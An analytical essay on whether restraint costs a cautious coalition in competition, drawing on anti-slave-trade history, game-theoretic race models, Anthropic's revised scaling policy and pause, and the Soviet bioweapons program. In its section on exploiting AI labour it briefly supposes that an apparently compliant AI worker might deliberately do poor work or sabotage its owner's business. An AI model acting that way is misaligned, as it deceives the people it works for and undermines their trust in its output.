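For decades, Britain's campaign against the slave trade achieved little. Britain paid Spain £400,000 under an 1817 treaty to end its trade, and persuaded most other slave-trading countries to agree in principle to end theirs. But few would let the Royal Navy search their ships, so slavers could escape by flying another country's flag, often that of the United States. Between 1811 and 1850, ships still carried an average of 525,000 enslaved people across the Atlantic each decade.

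More patrols helped only a little. The squadron off West Africa grew from fewer than ten ships before 1835 to about 30 after 1844. At the peak, more than 14 percent of the navy was hunting slavers, according to research by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan that Marginal Revolution summarizes. Over the whole campaign, the patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people, equal to only about 7 percent of the number shipped between 1811 and 1850 alone.

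Britain no longer traded in slaves itself, but its consumers helped fund the trade, which made it harder to suppress. In 1846 Parliament stopped favoring sugar from British colonies, and sales of slave-grown sugar rose. Producers in Brazil and Cuba responded by buying more slaves, and by the late 1840s the trade out of West Africa was almost as large as it had ever been.

The largest success came when Britain put pressure on Brazil, whose government was protecting the slave trade. By the middle of the century, nearly 80 percent of slave voyages across the Atlantic sailed under Brazilian or Portuguese flags. In 1845 Parliament authorized the navy to search Brazilian ships without Brazil's consent. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbors, burned slave ships and attacked depots on shore. Brazil moved to end the trade that September. Cuba, the last large importer, banned it in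 1867, also under British pressure. France had stopped in 1848 for its own reasons, after a revolution.

Britain could coerce Brazil this way because it had by far the strongest navy and Brazil could do little in return. It was much more careful with stronger countries. It backed down in 1841 when the United States objected to British officers checking whether ships were entitled to fly the American flag, and in 1845 it suspended a search agreement that had angered the French. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention*, an article on the campaign, concludes that liberals should use force sparingly and rethink the alternatives.

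After Britain banned the slave trade, rivals that continued it gained much of the sugar market. In the 35 years after the ban, sugar production fell by nearly 25 percent in Britain's Caribbean colonies and rose by more than 210 percent in competing slave economies. Britain's share of world production fell from 55 percent in 1805 to 15 percent in 1850. In this one industry, Britain clearly fell behind, and its rivals kept their advantage for decades.

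Britain remained the leading industrial and naval power after giving up slavery. Kaufmann and Pape describe Cuba and Brazil as weak states and find little evidence that British leaders worried about falling behind them. Sugar was a small part of Britain's growing economy, and the countries that took over the market were too far behind to use the profits to challenge it. If Britain's strongest rivals had gained as much, or if its navy had depended on slavery, giving up slavery might have been much more dangerous.

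Britain had also made its fortune from slavery before renouncing it. If Heblich and colleagues are right, abolition left in place about ten years' worth of growth already invested in mills and property. The case shows that a dominant power can stop preying on people without losing its dominance. It is much less informative about a coalition that never preyed on people, or one that starts out weaker than its rivals.

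A coalition also has to be willing to keep paying for so long. Kaufmann and Pape trace Britain's persistence to Protestant groups outside the established church, who saw slavery as part of a wider corruption for which God would punish England. After 1832 these groups made up about a fifth of voters and often decided which party governed. Kaufmann and Pape know of no other moral campaign abroad that clearly cost as much. For comparison, between 1975 and 1996 rich countries gave an average of 0.23 percent of national income in development aid that recipients did not have to spend on the donors' goods.

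### Victims who cannot resist

Carlsmith objects to drawing general conclusions from the success of liberal societies. They have done well for only about a century, and few of the possible ways to organize a society were tried in that time. Other arrangements, including very cruel ones, might compete better under conditions that have not yet existed. The evidence from slavery covers a longer period but is similarly limited, because every predator in it depended on human beings.

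The people preyed on caused many of the predator's losses by working slowly, running away, deserting or fighting back, and they sometimes won allies. Forethought's essay argues that much past moral progress happened because mistreated groups could protest and strike, and that this won't help beings who can't speak up for themselves. Factory farming is a current example. It did not exist in 1900 and now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year, and these animals can't organize to resist it.

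AI systems could be even easier to exploit. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people could design digital minds that enjoy serving and never complain, although their servitude might still be wrong. They also suggest that liberal values may have spread partly because they helped societies whose economies relied on human labor. If so, that advantage could disappear once human labor has no economic value.

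In the earlier example, a captor kept 15 from a human captive. An AI worker that produces 100, costs 30 to run and needs no guards would leave its owner 70. The owner would have no economic reason to treat it better, and mistreating it would not drive away any recruits. Some of the old costs would return if the AI were less compliant than it seemed, since it might do poor work on purpose or sabotage the business.

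Nobody knows whether AI systems can be harmed in a way that matters morally. If they can't, a morally constrained coalition can use them as its rivals do and lose nothing. If they can, its disadvantage depends on how much it costs to treat them well. Suppose treating each AI worker well costs 10 a year, so the coalition keeps 60 where a rival keeps 70. Suppose also that both reinvest everything, so the rival's resources grow by 7 percent a year and the coalition's by 6. A rival that starts with 1 percent of all resources would then need about 490 years to catch up. If AI makes both economies grow ten times as fast, at 70 and 60 percent a year, the rival would need only about 76 years.

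## Does the party willing to risk or burn more win a race?

A rival can also get ahead by accepting risks that a coalition refuses, or by using up resources that the coalition wants to keep. Wei Dai's button game shows how a party can win by being willing to take a risk, even if nobody ever takes one.

Two players, A and B, compete for a prize only one can win. A values its own victory at 3 points and B's at 2. B values its own victory at 3 and A's at 0. If both lose, each gets 0. A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing ends the game, with a 60 percent chance that A wins and a 40 percent chance that both lose. If A surrenders, B wins. If A passes, B gets the same three options, and pressing gives B a 60 percent chance of winning. If B also passes, each player has a 50 percent chance of winning.

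We can solve the game by working backward from the end. At the second step, B expects 1.8 points from pressing and 1.5 from passing, so it presses. A can foresee this, so passing is worth only 1.2 points to A, which is 60 percent of the 2 points it gets when B wins. Pressing is worth 1.8 points to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders and B wins without either side pressing the button.

B's advantage in the original game comes from its indifference to A's success. If B also valued A's victory at 2, with everything else unchanged, passing would be worth 2.5 points to B, more than the 1.8 it expects from pressing. Since B would pass, A would do best by passing too, and each would expect 2.5. B would prefer passing as long as it valued A's victory at more than 0.6, a fifth of what it gets from its own.

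A holds back partly because it gets some value from B's victory. If A also got nothing from B's victory, it would press immediately and win 60 percent of the time. As it is, A values a safe defeat more than a 60 percent chance of winning.

A surrenders only when the risk of ruin is between a third and a half. At a higher risk, B would rather pass, so A could safely pass too. At a lower risk, A would press the button. A's surrender also depends on its moving first. If B went first, it would press, because if it passed, A would pass too and B would have only an even chance of winning. A would have no opportunity to surrender, and both would lose with probability 40 percent.

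### Does a reckless rival have as much to lose?

Christiano expects recklessness to be a minor problem, where recklessness means accepting a risk of catastrophe that a more cautious competitor refuses. He assumes both sides want influence over the distant future, so a competitor that ends the world loses its own share too. For example, an AI that wants to make paperclips can't make any if it destroys everything.

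But B is in this position. It values winning as much as A does and gains nothing from a disaster, yet it would press because it expects little from playing safe. The risk a rival will accept depends on how much it could gain relative to what it already expects to have. A rival with 1 percent of all influence that could double its share would profit on average from any gamble with less than a 50 percent chance of ending the world. A coalition with 99 percent should refuse any gamble with more than a 1 percent chance of ruin, for the same reason that it has no use for threats to destroy the world. The two might behave very differently even if they cared equally about the distant future.

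Such gambles also add up. Suppose a rival that holds 1 percent of the world takes six gambles in a row, each of which doubles its share but carries a 10 percent chance of ruining the world. The world has a 53 percent chance of surviving all six, and if it does, the rival holds 64 percent of it. The rival's expected share rises from 1 percent to 34, while the coalition's falls from 99 percent to 19. That is a large loss, though the example assumes that such profitable gambles exist and that the coalition does nothing to stop them. Christiano's reason is much stronger for a rival that already holds a large share.

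It also assumes that the rival understands the danger. Carlsmith points out that less reflective or cautious agents might have a competitive advantage even when they make mistakes by their own standards. A developer that puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 10 may behave just as recklessly as one that doesn't care.

### Burning one galaxy to win the next

A race can also be wasteful without being dangerous. In a scenario known as burning the cosmic commons, after a paper by the economist Robin Hanson, civilizations use up most of what they own in a hurry to claim new territory. Dai describes a simple version in which two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns some of its half to send out ships, and wins a share of the new galaxy equal to its share of the total burned. If A burns *c*<sub>A</sub> and B burns *c*<sub>B</sub>, A ends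 up with

*U* = (0.5 − *c*<sub>A</sub>) + *c*<sub>A</sub>/(*c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>).

If A burns slightly more, it loses that amount of the old galaxy and gains new territory at a rate of *c*<sub>B</sub>/(*c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>)² per unit burned. A should keep burning until this rate falls to 1. When both players do so, each burns 0.25, gets half the new galaxy and ends up with 0.75. If they had agreed to burn almost nothing and split the new galaxy, each would have had about 1.

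Both players would welcome that agreement, but it needs enforcement. If A burns nothing, B can burn a tiny amount and take the whole new galaxy, leaving B with almost 1.5 and A with 0.5.

It may be impossible to agree not to burn resources for speed with a rival that has locust-like values, because a rival that values growth and consumption for their own sake would gain nothing from the promise. Even a paperclip maximizer, as Carlsmith notes, would consider it crazy to burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster, and would gladly promise not to.

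Dai doesn't apply his formula to such a rival, but it covers the case. Suppose the rival burns its entire 0.5. The coalition's best reply is to burn about 0.21, which wins it 29 percent of the new galaxy. The coalition then ends up with 0.59 in total and the rival with 0.71. If the coalition instead copied the rival and burned everything, the two would stay level at 0.5 each, which is less than the 0.59 the coalition gets by falling behind.

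The gap becomes much more serious when the contest is repeated. Suppose there is always another galaxy, the rival always burns everything it has, and the coalition always chooses its best reply to the current contest. The coalition's holdings level off at about 0.62 of a galaxy, no matter how many contests there are. The rival eventually wins nearly all of every new galaxy and burns it to reach the next. If the two sides had shared 100 new galaxies without waste, the coalition would have had more than 50. If the coalition also burned everything, it would keep level with the rival, but each side would have only half a galaxy at the end of each contest.

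Few rivals would be pure locusts, but Carlsmith worries about a gradual pressure in that direction. Anyone who starts to value power for its own sake may gain a small advantage, and competition would then favor whoever goes further. He thinks the result could be very bad, though not necessarily worthless, since a civilization that builds spaceships has to be intelligent and might also be conscious.

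### How much would a race for space burn?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that burning more resources would win much territory. He thinks a very small fraction of a civilization's resources would be enough to launch an enormous number of probes at close to the maximum possible speed. If so, even rivals who never negotiated would waste little, and a locust-like rival would gain almost nothing by burning the rest. He also expects negotiation to be fairly easy, because he thinks strongly locust-like values are unlikely. He was not confident in any of this and said he had not looked into it seriously.

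Dai first answered with a passage written by a language model. According to the passage, the energy needed to accelerate a probe rises without limit as the probe approaches the speed of light. A probe that has to slow down at its destination may also need to carry fuel to do so. Another commenter objected that the passage contained too few numbers to settle anything. Beyond some speed, going faster brings no meaningful advantage, and converting a galaxy's mass into extra speed takes time, while the frontier keeps moving.

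A rough calculation supports the objection. A probe needs about 3.5 times as much energy to reach 99.9 percent of the speed of light as to reach 99 percent. Ignoring the expansion of space, the faster probe would finish a journey of a billion light years about 9 million years earlier. That could matter greatly if whoever arrives first keeps everything. But a one-tonne probe at the higher speed has kinetic energy equivalent to only about 21 tonnes of mass, while the Sun has a mass of about 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> tonnes. Even with heavy losses and a lot of fuel for slowing down, a civilization could launch a huge number of such probes without burning much of a single star.

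Dai conceded that his first answer was inconclusive and offered another. A rival could burn resources to build more colony ships, and warships to escort them, rather than to travel faster. If ships can't travel directly to the far reaches of the universe, each new colony would also have new targets within range, so a rival that can harvest stars quickly would have a reason to burn them repeatedly. His galaxy formula reflects this intuition: a player who burns twice as much always gets a larger share. If Greenblatt is right, the formula should level off after a tiny amount of burning, and the locust-like rival's advantage would nearly vanish. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether a large fleet can take territory from those who arrived first.

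Nor does Dai think that easy negotiation would be enough, since the cautious player in his button game loses without a fight.

### Cutting corners to finish first

Races on Earth involve both wasted resources and danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a level of 0.8 leaves a 20 percent chance of disaster. Capability decides the race when *μ* is high, but when *μ* is low, a team can overtake a much more capable one by choosing a lower safety level.

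Each team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* measures the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. By this measure, B in Dai's game has an enmity of 1 and A an enmity of a third.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety *s* by a small *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* times *e*. The team wins one time in *n*, and when it does, the cut raises the chance of a disaster by *ε*. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety.

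The paper also solves the race for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Its formulas give the following chances of disaster when *μ* is 1.5:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
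| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Reducing enmity lowers the risk in every case, and having fewer teams lowers it in most. Armstrong and his coauthors therefore suggest building trust, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. They were surprised to find that information can increase the risk. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut corners on safety, and when all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader has to worry about whoever is close behind. When capabilities are known to all, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 if enmity is 1 and 0.6 if enmity is 0.5.

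All teams in the model have the same enmity, so its results show how dangerous a race becomes but not whether a reckless team beats a careful one. That can be calculated from the scoring rule. Suppose two teams don't know their capabilities, and one chooses complete safety while the other chooses a safety level of 0.75. If *μ* is 1.5, the less careful team finishes first 65 percent of the time. A quarter of those victories end in disaster, so it succeeds 49 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the careful team. If both teams had chosen complete safety, each would have succeeded half the time, so being less careful puts a team ahead of its rival but slightly lowers its own chance of success.

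If *μ* is only 0.5, the less careful team finishes first 87.5 percent of the time and succeeds 66 percent of the time. The careful team's chance falls to 12.5 percent. So recklessness is an advantage when caution slows a team by more than skill can make up for. The model probably makes the prize too large, since it has a single winner and no second chances. It also leaves out that customers or governments might punish a team for cutting corners.

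### Anthropic's pledge to pause

AI companies have made public promises about how careful they will be, and competition has tested those promises. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original text said that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause.

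Anthropic introduced the first demanding set of safeguards in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 protections. These include filters meant to stop people with modest resources from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) reports that it could do this alone and at a reasonable cost. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of Anthropic's first.

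However, the company had been loosening some details. It lengthened the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six in October 2024, according to the list of past changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In the month it activated ASL-3, it also decided that the standard's security measures need not stop sophisticated insiders. These changes are weak evidence of competitive pressure because the company gave technical reasons for both. It said that rushed assessments had left less time to improve the tests, and that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of people using unguarded models, which theft by a few insiders would not greatly affect.

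Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite is much stronger evidence. The company dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. It argued in the new policy that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It added that this had not yet happened. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

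Anthropic gave other reasons besides competition for changing its policy. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and governments had acted slowly. It also says some safeguards in the old policy might have been impossible for one company to achieve, citing a RAND report that called the highest level of protection against theft by the most capable states "currently not possible". But a company that has promised to pause without a safeguard can still keep that promise by pausing, even if the safeguard is impossible.

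thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic did carry out the ASL-3 safeguards, so it seems too strong to conclude, as some did, that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. The episode fits a narrower pattern, in which a company keeps a promise while doing so is easy and revises it before the harder part takes effect.

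### Promises that depend on competitors

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also includes commitments that depend on what Anthropic's competitors do. These commitments mostly concern "highly capable" models, which could roughly double the pace of AI progress or replace Anthropic's researchers.

If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument, it will delay as needed to match their precautions. If a single competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make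 a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The promise that applies when Anthropic is in the lead resembles how the leading team behaves in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where it is as careful as its lead allows. Keeping this promise slows Anthropic down but should not lose it first place. The promise to match careful competitors protects it in a similar way. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is where a cautious company has the most to lose. For such cases, the policy says only that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it may pause even when none of these commitments applies. The July 2026 version of the policy was still current in early December.

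Conditional promises can help if companies can check on each other, because each then knows that its restraint won't simply let someone else win the race. But Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell what situation it is in. Under its policy, the promises to delay apply only if there is clear or strong evidence about competitors, so the policy favors continuing when competitors are secretive or the evidence is uncertain.

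Any developer that considers itself more responsible than the others can also use Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. If several do, each will see its own progress as a way to keep careless developers from setting the pace, and none will pause.

### Calls to slow down

By the summer of 2026, some employees were asking their companies to coordinate. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, a technical employee at OpenAI, who compared rapid AI progress to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that survival required companies to slow the race together. The article also reports two obstacles to slowing down, which were that about 40 percent of the stock market depended on expectations about AI and that American companies and officials feared slowing down alone would give China the lead.

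In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader may benefit from a slowdown that preserves the current ranking, so its support is less surprising than support from a company that is behind. Karpf doesn't think AI companies should set the pace.

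In November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Anthropic "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would put profits first.

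Releasing models more slowly doesn't necessarily slow the race. A company that keeps a model to itself gives up sales, but it can still use the model to build the next one. Anthropic's spokesperson made a related point to Mills, saying that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company's responsibility begins in training.

On November 30, six days after the Axios article, Anthropic postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. It was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Nolan and Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, both report that Anthropic could extend the delay if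 it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently did not expect a six-week delay to ruin its position, though one morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence of how much restraint hurts a company. A delay that let a competitor take the lead would be a harder test.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he believes restraint can even bring a company advantages. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. If he is right, competition for staff leads companies to copy each other's good behavior instead of each other's shortcuts. The evidence is mostly his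 own account, and a practice that helps with hiring may require a company to give up much less than a long pause would.

He also wants all developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to advance the next one. On its own, Anthropic will try out a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the shortest period he proposes. The shorter wait may partly reflect caution about an untested rule, but a company that waited 90 days while its rivals waited none would also risk falling behind.

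Amodei still rejects a complete stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this means high enmity towards those states, and high enmity leads teams in their model to take the greatest risks.

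## What happened when the United States renounced biological weapons and the Soviet Union did not?

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons. About two years later, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own program. The Soviet Union seemed to have a lot to gain from being the only superpower that kept these weapons, because they are offense-dominant, meaning that attacking with them costs far less than defending against them.

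### Why the United States stopped

Nixon (1969) announced the decision in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, warning of "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including global epidemics. He limited future work to defense and endorsed a British treaty proposal that only Canada had supported until then. He said he hoped the American example would contribute to peace.

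Nixon's advisers also had more self-interested reasons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who wrote papers for Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser, describes them in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*. When Meselson visited the army's biological research center in 1963, a colonel told him that anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons as a strategic weapon. Meselson thought its low cost was the best possible reason to get rid of it. The United States could afford a huge nuclear arsenal and most countries could not, so it had no interest in introducing a strategic weapon that anyone could buy. Meselson also recalls that the armed services showed little interest in biological weapons because commanders could not predict what an attack would do.

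However, the book review *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology points out that secret American field trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a mass scale. On this view, the renunciation was partly an attempt to mislead other countries into thinking biological weapons weren't worth the effort. Both accounts could be right, since a weapon that can kill a great many people may still be of little use to a general who can't predict how many it will kill.

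Politics also influenced the decision. Declassified documents in Wampler (2001), *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, show that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a policy review in April 1969 because he expected growing criticism. The day after Nixon announced the ban, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved it. In February 1970 Nixon extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Kissinger later told Meselson that the only argument that mattered to Nixon was about the president's credibility.

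Nixon gave up the ability to respond in kind to a biological attack, but his classified order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (Office of the Historian), kept chemical weapons to deter other countries from using theirs and to retaliate if they did.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet Union opposed the British draft treaty at first but changed its position in 1971. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the two superpowers then removed two important provisions from the draft, a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing or stockpiling the weapons. Governments signed it in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

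Meselson thinks a treaty without inspection is still worth having, for a reason he learned from a former Soviet arms negotiator. When officials meet to discuss starting a secret program, someone from the foreign ministry can ask what will happen if other countries find out. A head of state caught lying will find it hard to negotiate about anything else. But this risk did not stop the Soviet leaders, who approved the expansion of their weapons program a few months before they signed the treaty.

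Later attempts to add inspections also failed. In 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected a proposed inspection agreement. The administration doubted that inspectors could verify compliance and worried about exposing defensive research and business secrets.

### The largest program in history

The Soviet program dated from 1928, but the expansion made it by far the largest any country has had. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, many of them under civilian cover. About 65,000 people worked on the program, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of the history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. At least seven or eight of the plants were meant for wartime production, and together they could have made thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order to start.

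The expansion had more to do with Soviet politics than with anything the United States did. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) attributes much of it to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology was far behind the West's, and Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetic engineering. He supposedly said that the party would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. He found an ally in Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of biological warfare, who faced colleagues who considered the existing program ineffective.

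Soviet officials distrusted the American renunciation, even though foreign journalists had watched the United States destroy its weapons. In 1972 a Soviet delegation visited an American weapons center that was becoming a cancer laboratory, and the delegation's leader complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the American program had continued in secret. In Zilinskas's view, senior KGB officers probably knew this was false, but the claim helped to justify the Soviet program.

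American agencies had made the suspicion more reasonable. After November 1969, and until mid-1971, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States still had a secret offensive program, apparently without informing the White House. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought these stories might have led the Soviet Union to expand its anthrax program. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. The Central Committee papers he had seen never mention the deception, but they begin only in 1986, so they are little help in establishing Soviet thinking in 1971.

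A Senate investigation revealed in 1975 that the CIA had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins in violation of Nixon's order. The revelation may have confirmed Soviet suspicions, but it came too late to explain the expansion of the Soviet program.

According to Leitenberg, nearly every line of research in the illicit Soviet program after 1972 copied something already visible in the American program before 1969, and careless American publications had helped. This supports Meselson's argument, because a leading power that develops a cheap weapon may also be developing it for its rivals.

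### What the Soviet Union gained

A secret weapon is nearly useless for making threats. To deter or compel anyone with its biological weapons, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal them, which after 1975 would have meant admitting that it was breaking a treaty. Marshal Kliment Voroshilov came close to making such a threat in 1938, when he declared that the country was "fully prepared" to use bacteriological weapons against an enemy who used them first. Even then, other Soviet leaders thought he had been indiscreet. Nothing suggests that the later program ever won a concession in a crisis.

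The Soviet program could still have mattered in a war. Soviet leaders ordered the defense ministry to work out how to use the weapons, and the wartime plants suggest that someone expected to need them. But secrecy probably limited the weapons' place in the main war plans. Zilinskas describes a two-volume study of Soviet strategy, based on interviews with former planners and analysts in the early 1990s, in which the word "biological" never appears. The program was classified even more highly than nuclear weapons, so those planners may not have known about it.

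The Soviet weapons also had serious limits. Leitenberg reports that the delivery systems could not reach the continental United States, and he found no evidence of a biological warhead for long-range missiles. Europe and China were the likely targets. The stockpile in 1990 still contained only conventional strains, despite almost two decades of work on genetic engineering.

The program's clearest harm was to Soviet citizens. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, and at least 68 people died. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Meselson later led an investigation, published as *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), which found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the facility. Reports of the accident also worsened relations with the United States, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes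 declassified documents.

Exposure of the Soviet program caused the trouble that the Soviet negotiator had predicted, but only after a scientist defected to Britain in 1989. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close the program. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it but repeatedly denied it to President Bush and Margaret Thatcher, while his country was short of food and beginning to break up.

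The penalties were still fairly mild. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program had existed and promised to end it, but he left the same military officials in charge. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* says the Russian military hid the remnants of the program from the country's civilian leaders. Russia agreed that year to open its military laboratories to visits, then stalled the negotiations until they ended in 1996. Three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. By the definition of a lasting advantage, the Soviet Union doesn't seem to have gained one, despite the mild penalties.

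### Was the West lucky?

On a less comfortable reading, the West escaped a danger it knew little about. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, outsiders learned the full size of the Soviet program only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. Without the accident at Sverdlovsk, Western governments would have had even less reason to suspect it. If war had broken out in Europe in the 1980s, NATO could have faced weapons it did not expect.

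The absence of a disaster is weak evidence against this reading. If the chance of a major war between the superpowers had been 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one from 1975 to 1992 would have been about 84 percent, however much damage the Soviet weapons could have done.

But it doesn't follow that the United States should have kept its own biological weapons. They would not have protected Europeans from infection or revealed the Soviet program. The United States could only have used them to threaten retaliation, which it could already do with nuclear weapons. The West's weakness was that it knew too little about the Soviet program, which also made it harder to prepare vaccines and other defenses against the right threats.

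The nuclear arsenal makes this an unusually easy test of restraint. The United States could give up one way of killing millions of people because it had another. Some Soviet officers made the same argument against their own program, saying that the country's growing nuclear strength left no need for biological weapons. A coalition with no other means of deterring its rival would be taking a much larger risk. (Whether relying on nuclear retaliation is itself a form of copying is a separate issue.)

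The United States also gave up very little that it wanted. Britain lost an estimated 1.8 percent of national income a year by turning against the slave trade, while Nixon abandoned weapons that his own forces had hardly tried to buy. His decision is therefore better evidence that restraint can be easy when a weapon has little use than that a coalition can bear to give up something valuable. It is also evidence that setting an example may not be enough to make a rival follow. The United States kept its promise almost completely, but the Soviet Union continued its own program, either because it didn't believe the promise or because it found disbelief convenient.

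### Giving up mirror life in advance

Some scientists now want to renounce mirror life before anyone creates it. Mirror organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in all known living things. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reports that scientists might be able to create them in the next ten to 30 years.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that mirror bacteria could be catastrophic. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a summary of the warning, explains that the bacteria would have no natural predators and might grow unchecked inside people and many other multicellular organisms. Defenses against them would be severely limited. The group included prominent immunologists and planned meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore to discuss what to do, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI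 (2025)).

International bodies have since taken up the warning. In February 2026, the World Health Organization recommended clear limits on self-replicating mirror organisms while allowing research on useful mirror molecules, according to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026). The next month, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called for a global forum to decide what the limits should be. But ECOticias notes that there is no widely accepted way to turn scientists' agreement into a rule that binds everyone. In November, Kalra and colleagues still described the policy discussions as emerging.

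Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror-image molecules, says that mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science. He and others argue in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, an MIT Technology Review article from April 2026, that it is too early for a broad moratorium on early-stage research. They could still agree on the WHO's approach, which would let work on molecules continue. It is harder to decide how close to a living organism that work may come.

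If one laboratory refused to join, the others would probably not lose influence to it, because an escaped mirror organism might threaten the laboratory's own country as much as any other. The Soviet Union, by contrast, could aim its weapons at other countries. Copying the laboratory would only create more places from which an organism could escape, but refusing to copy it would not keep anyone safe. The deaths at Sverdlovsk occurred downwind and then stopped, whereas a mirror organism that could reproduce in the wild might keep spreading. Nuclear weapons would not help either, because a threat of retaliation can't prevent an accident or deter a scientist who thinks the danger is exaggerated.

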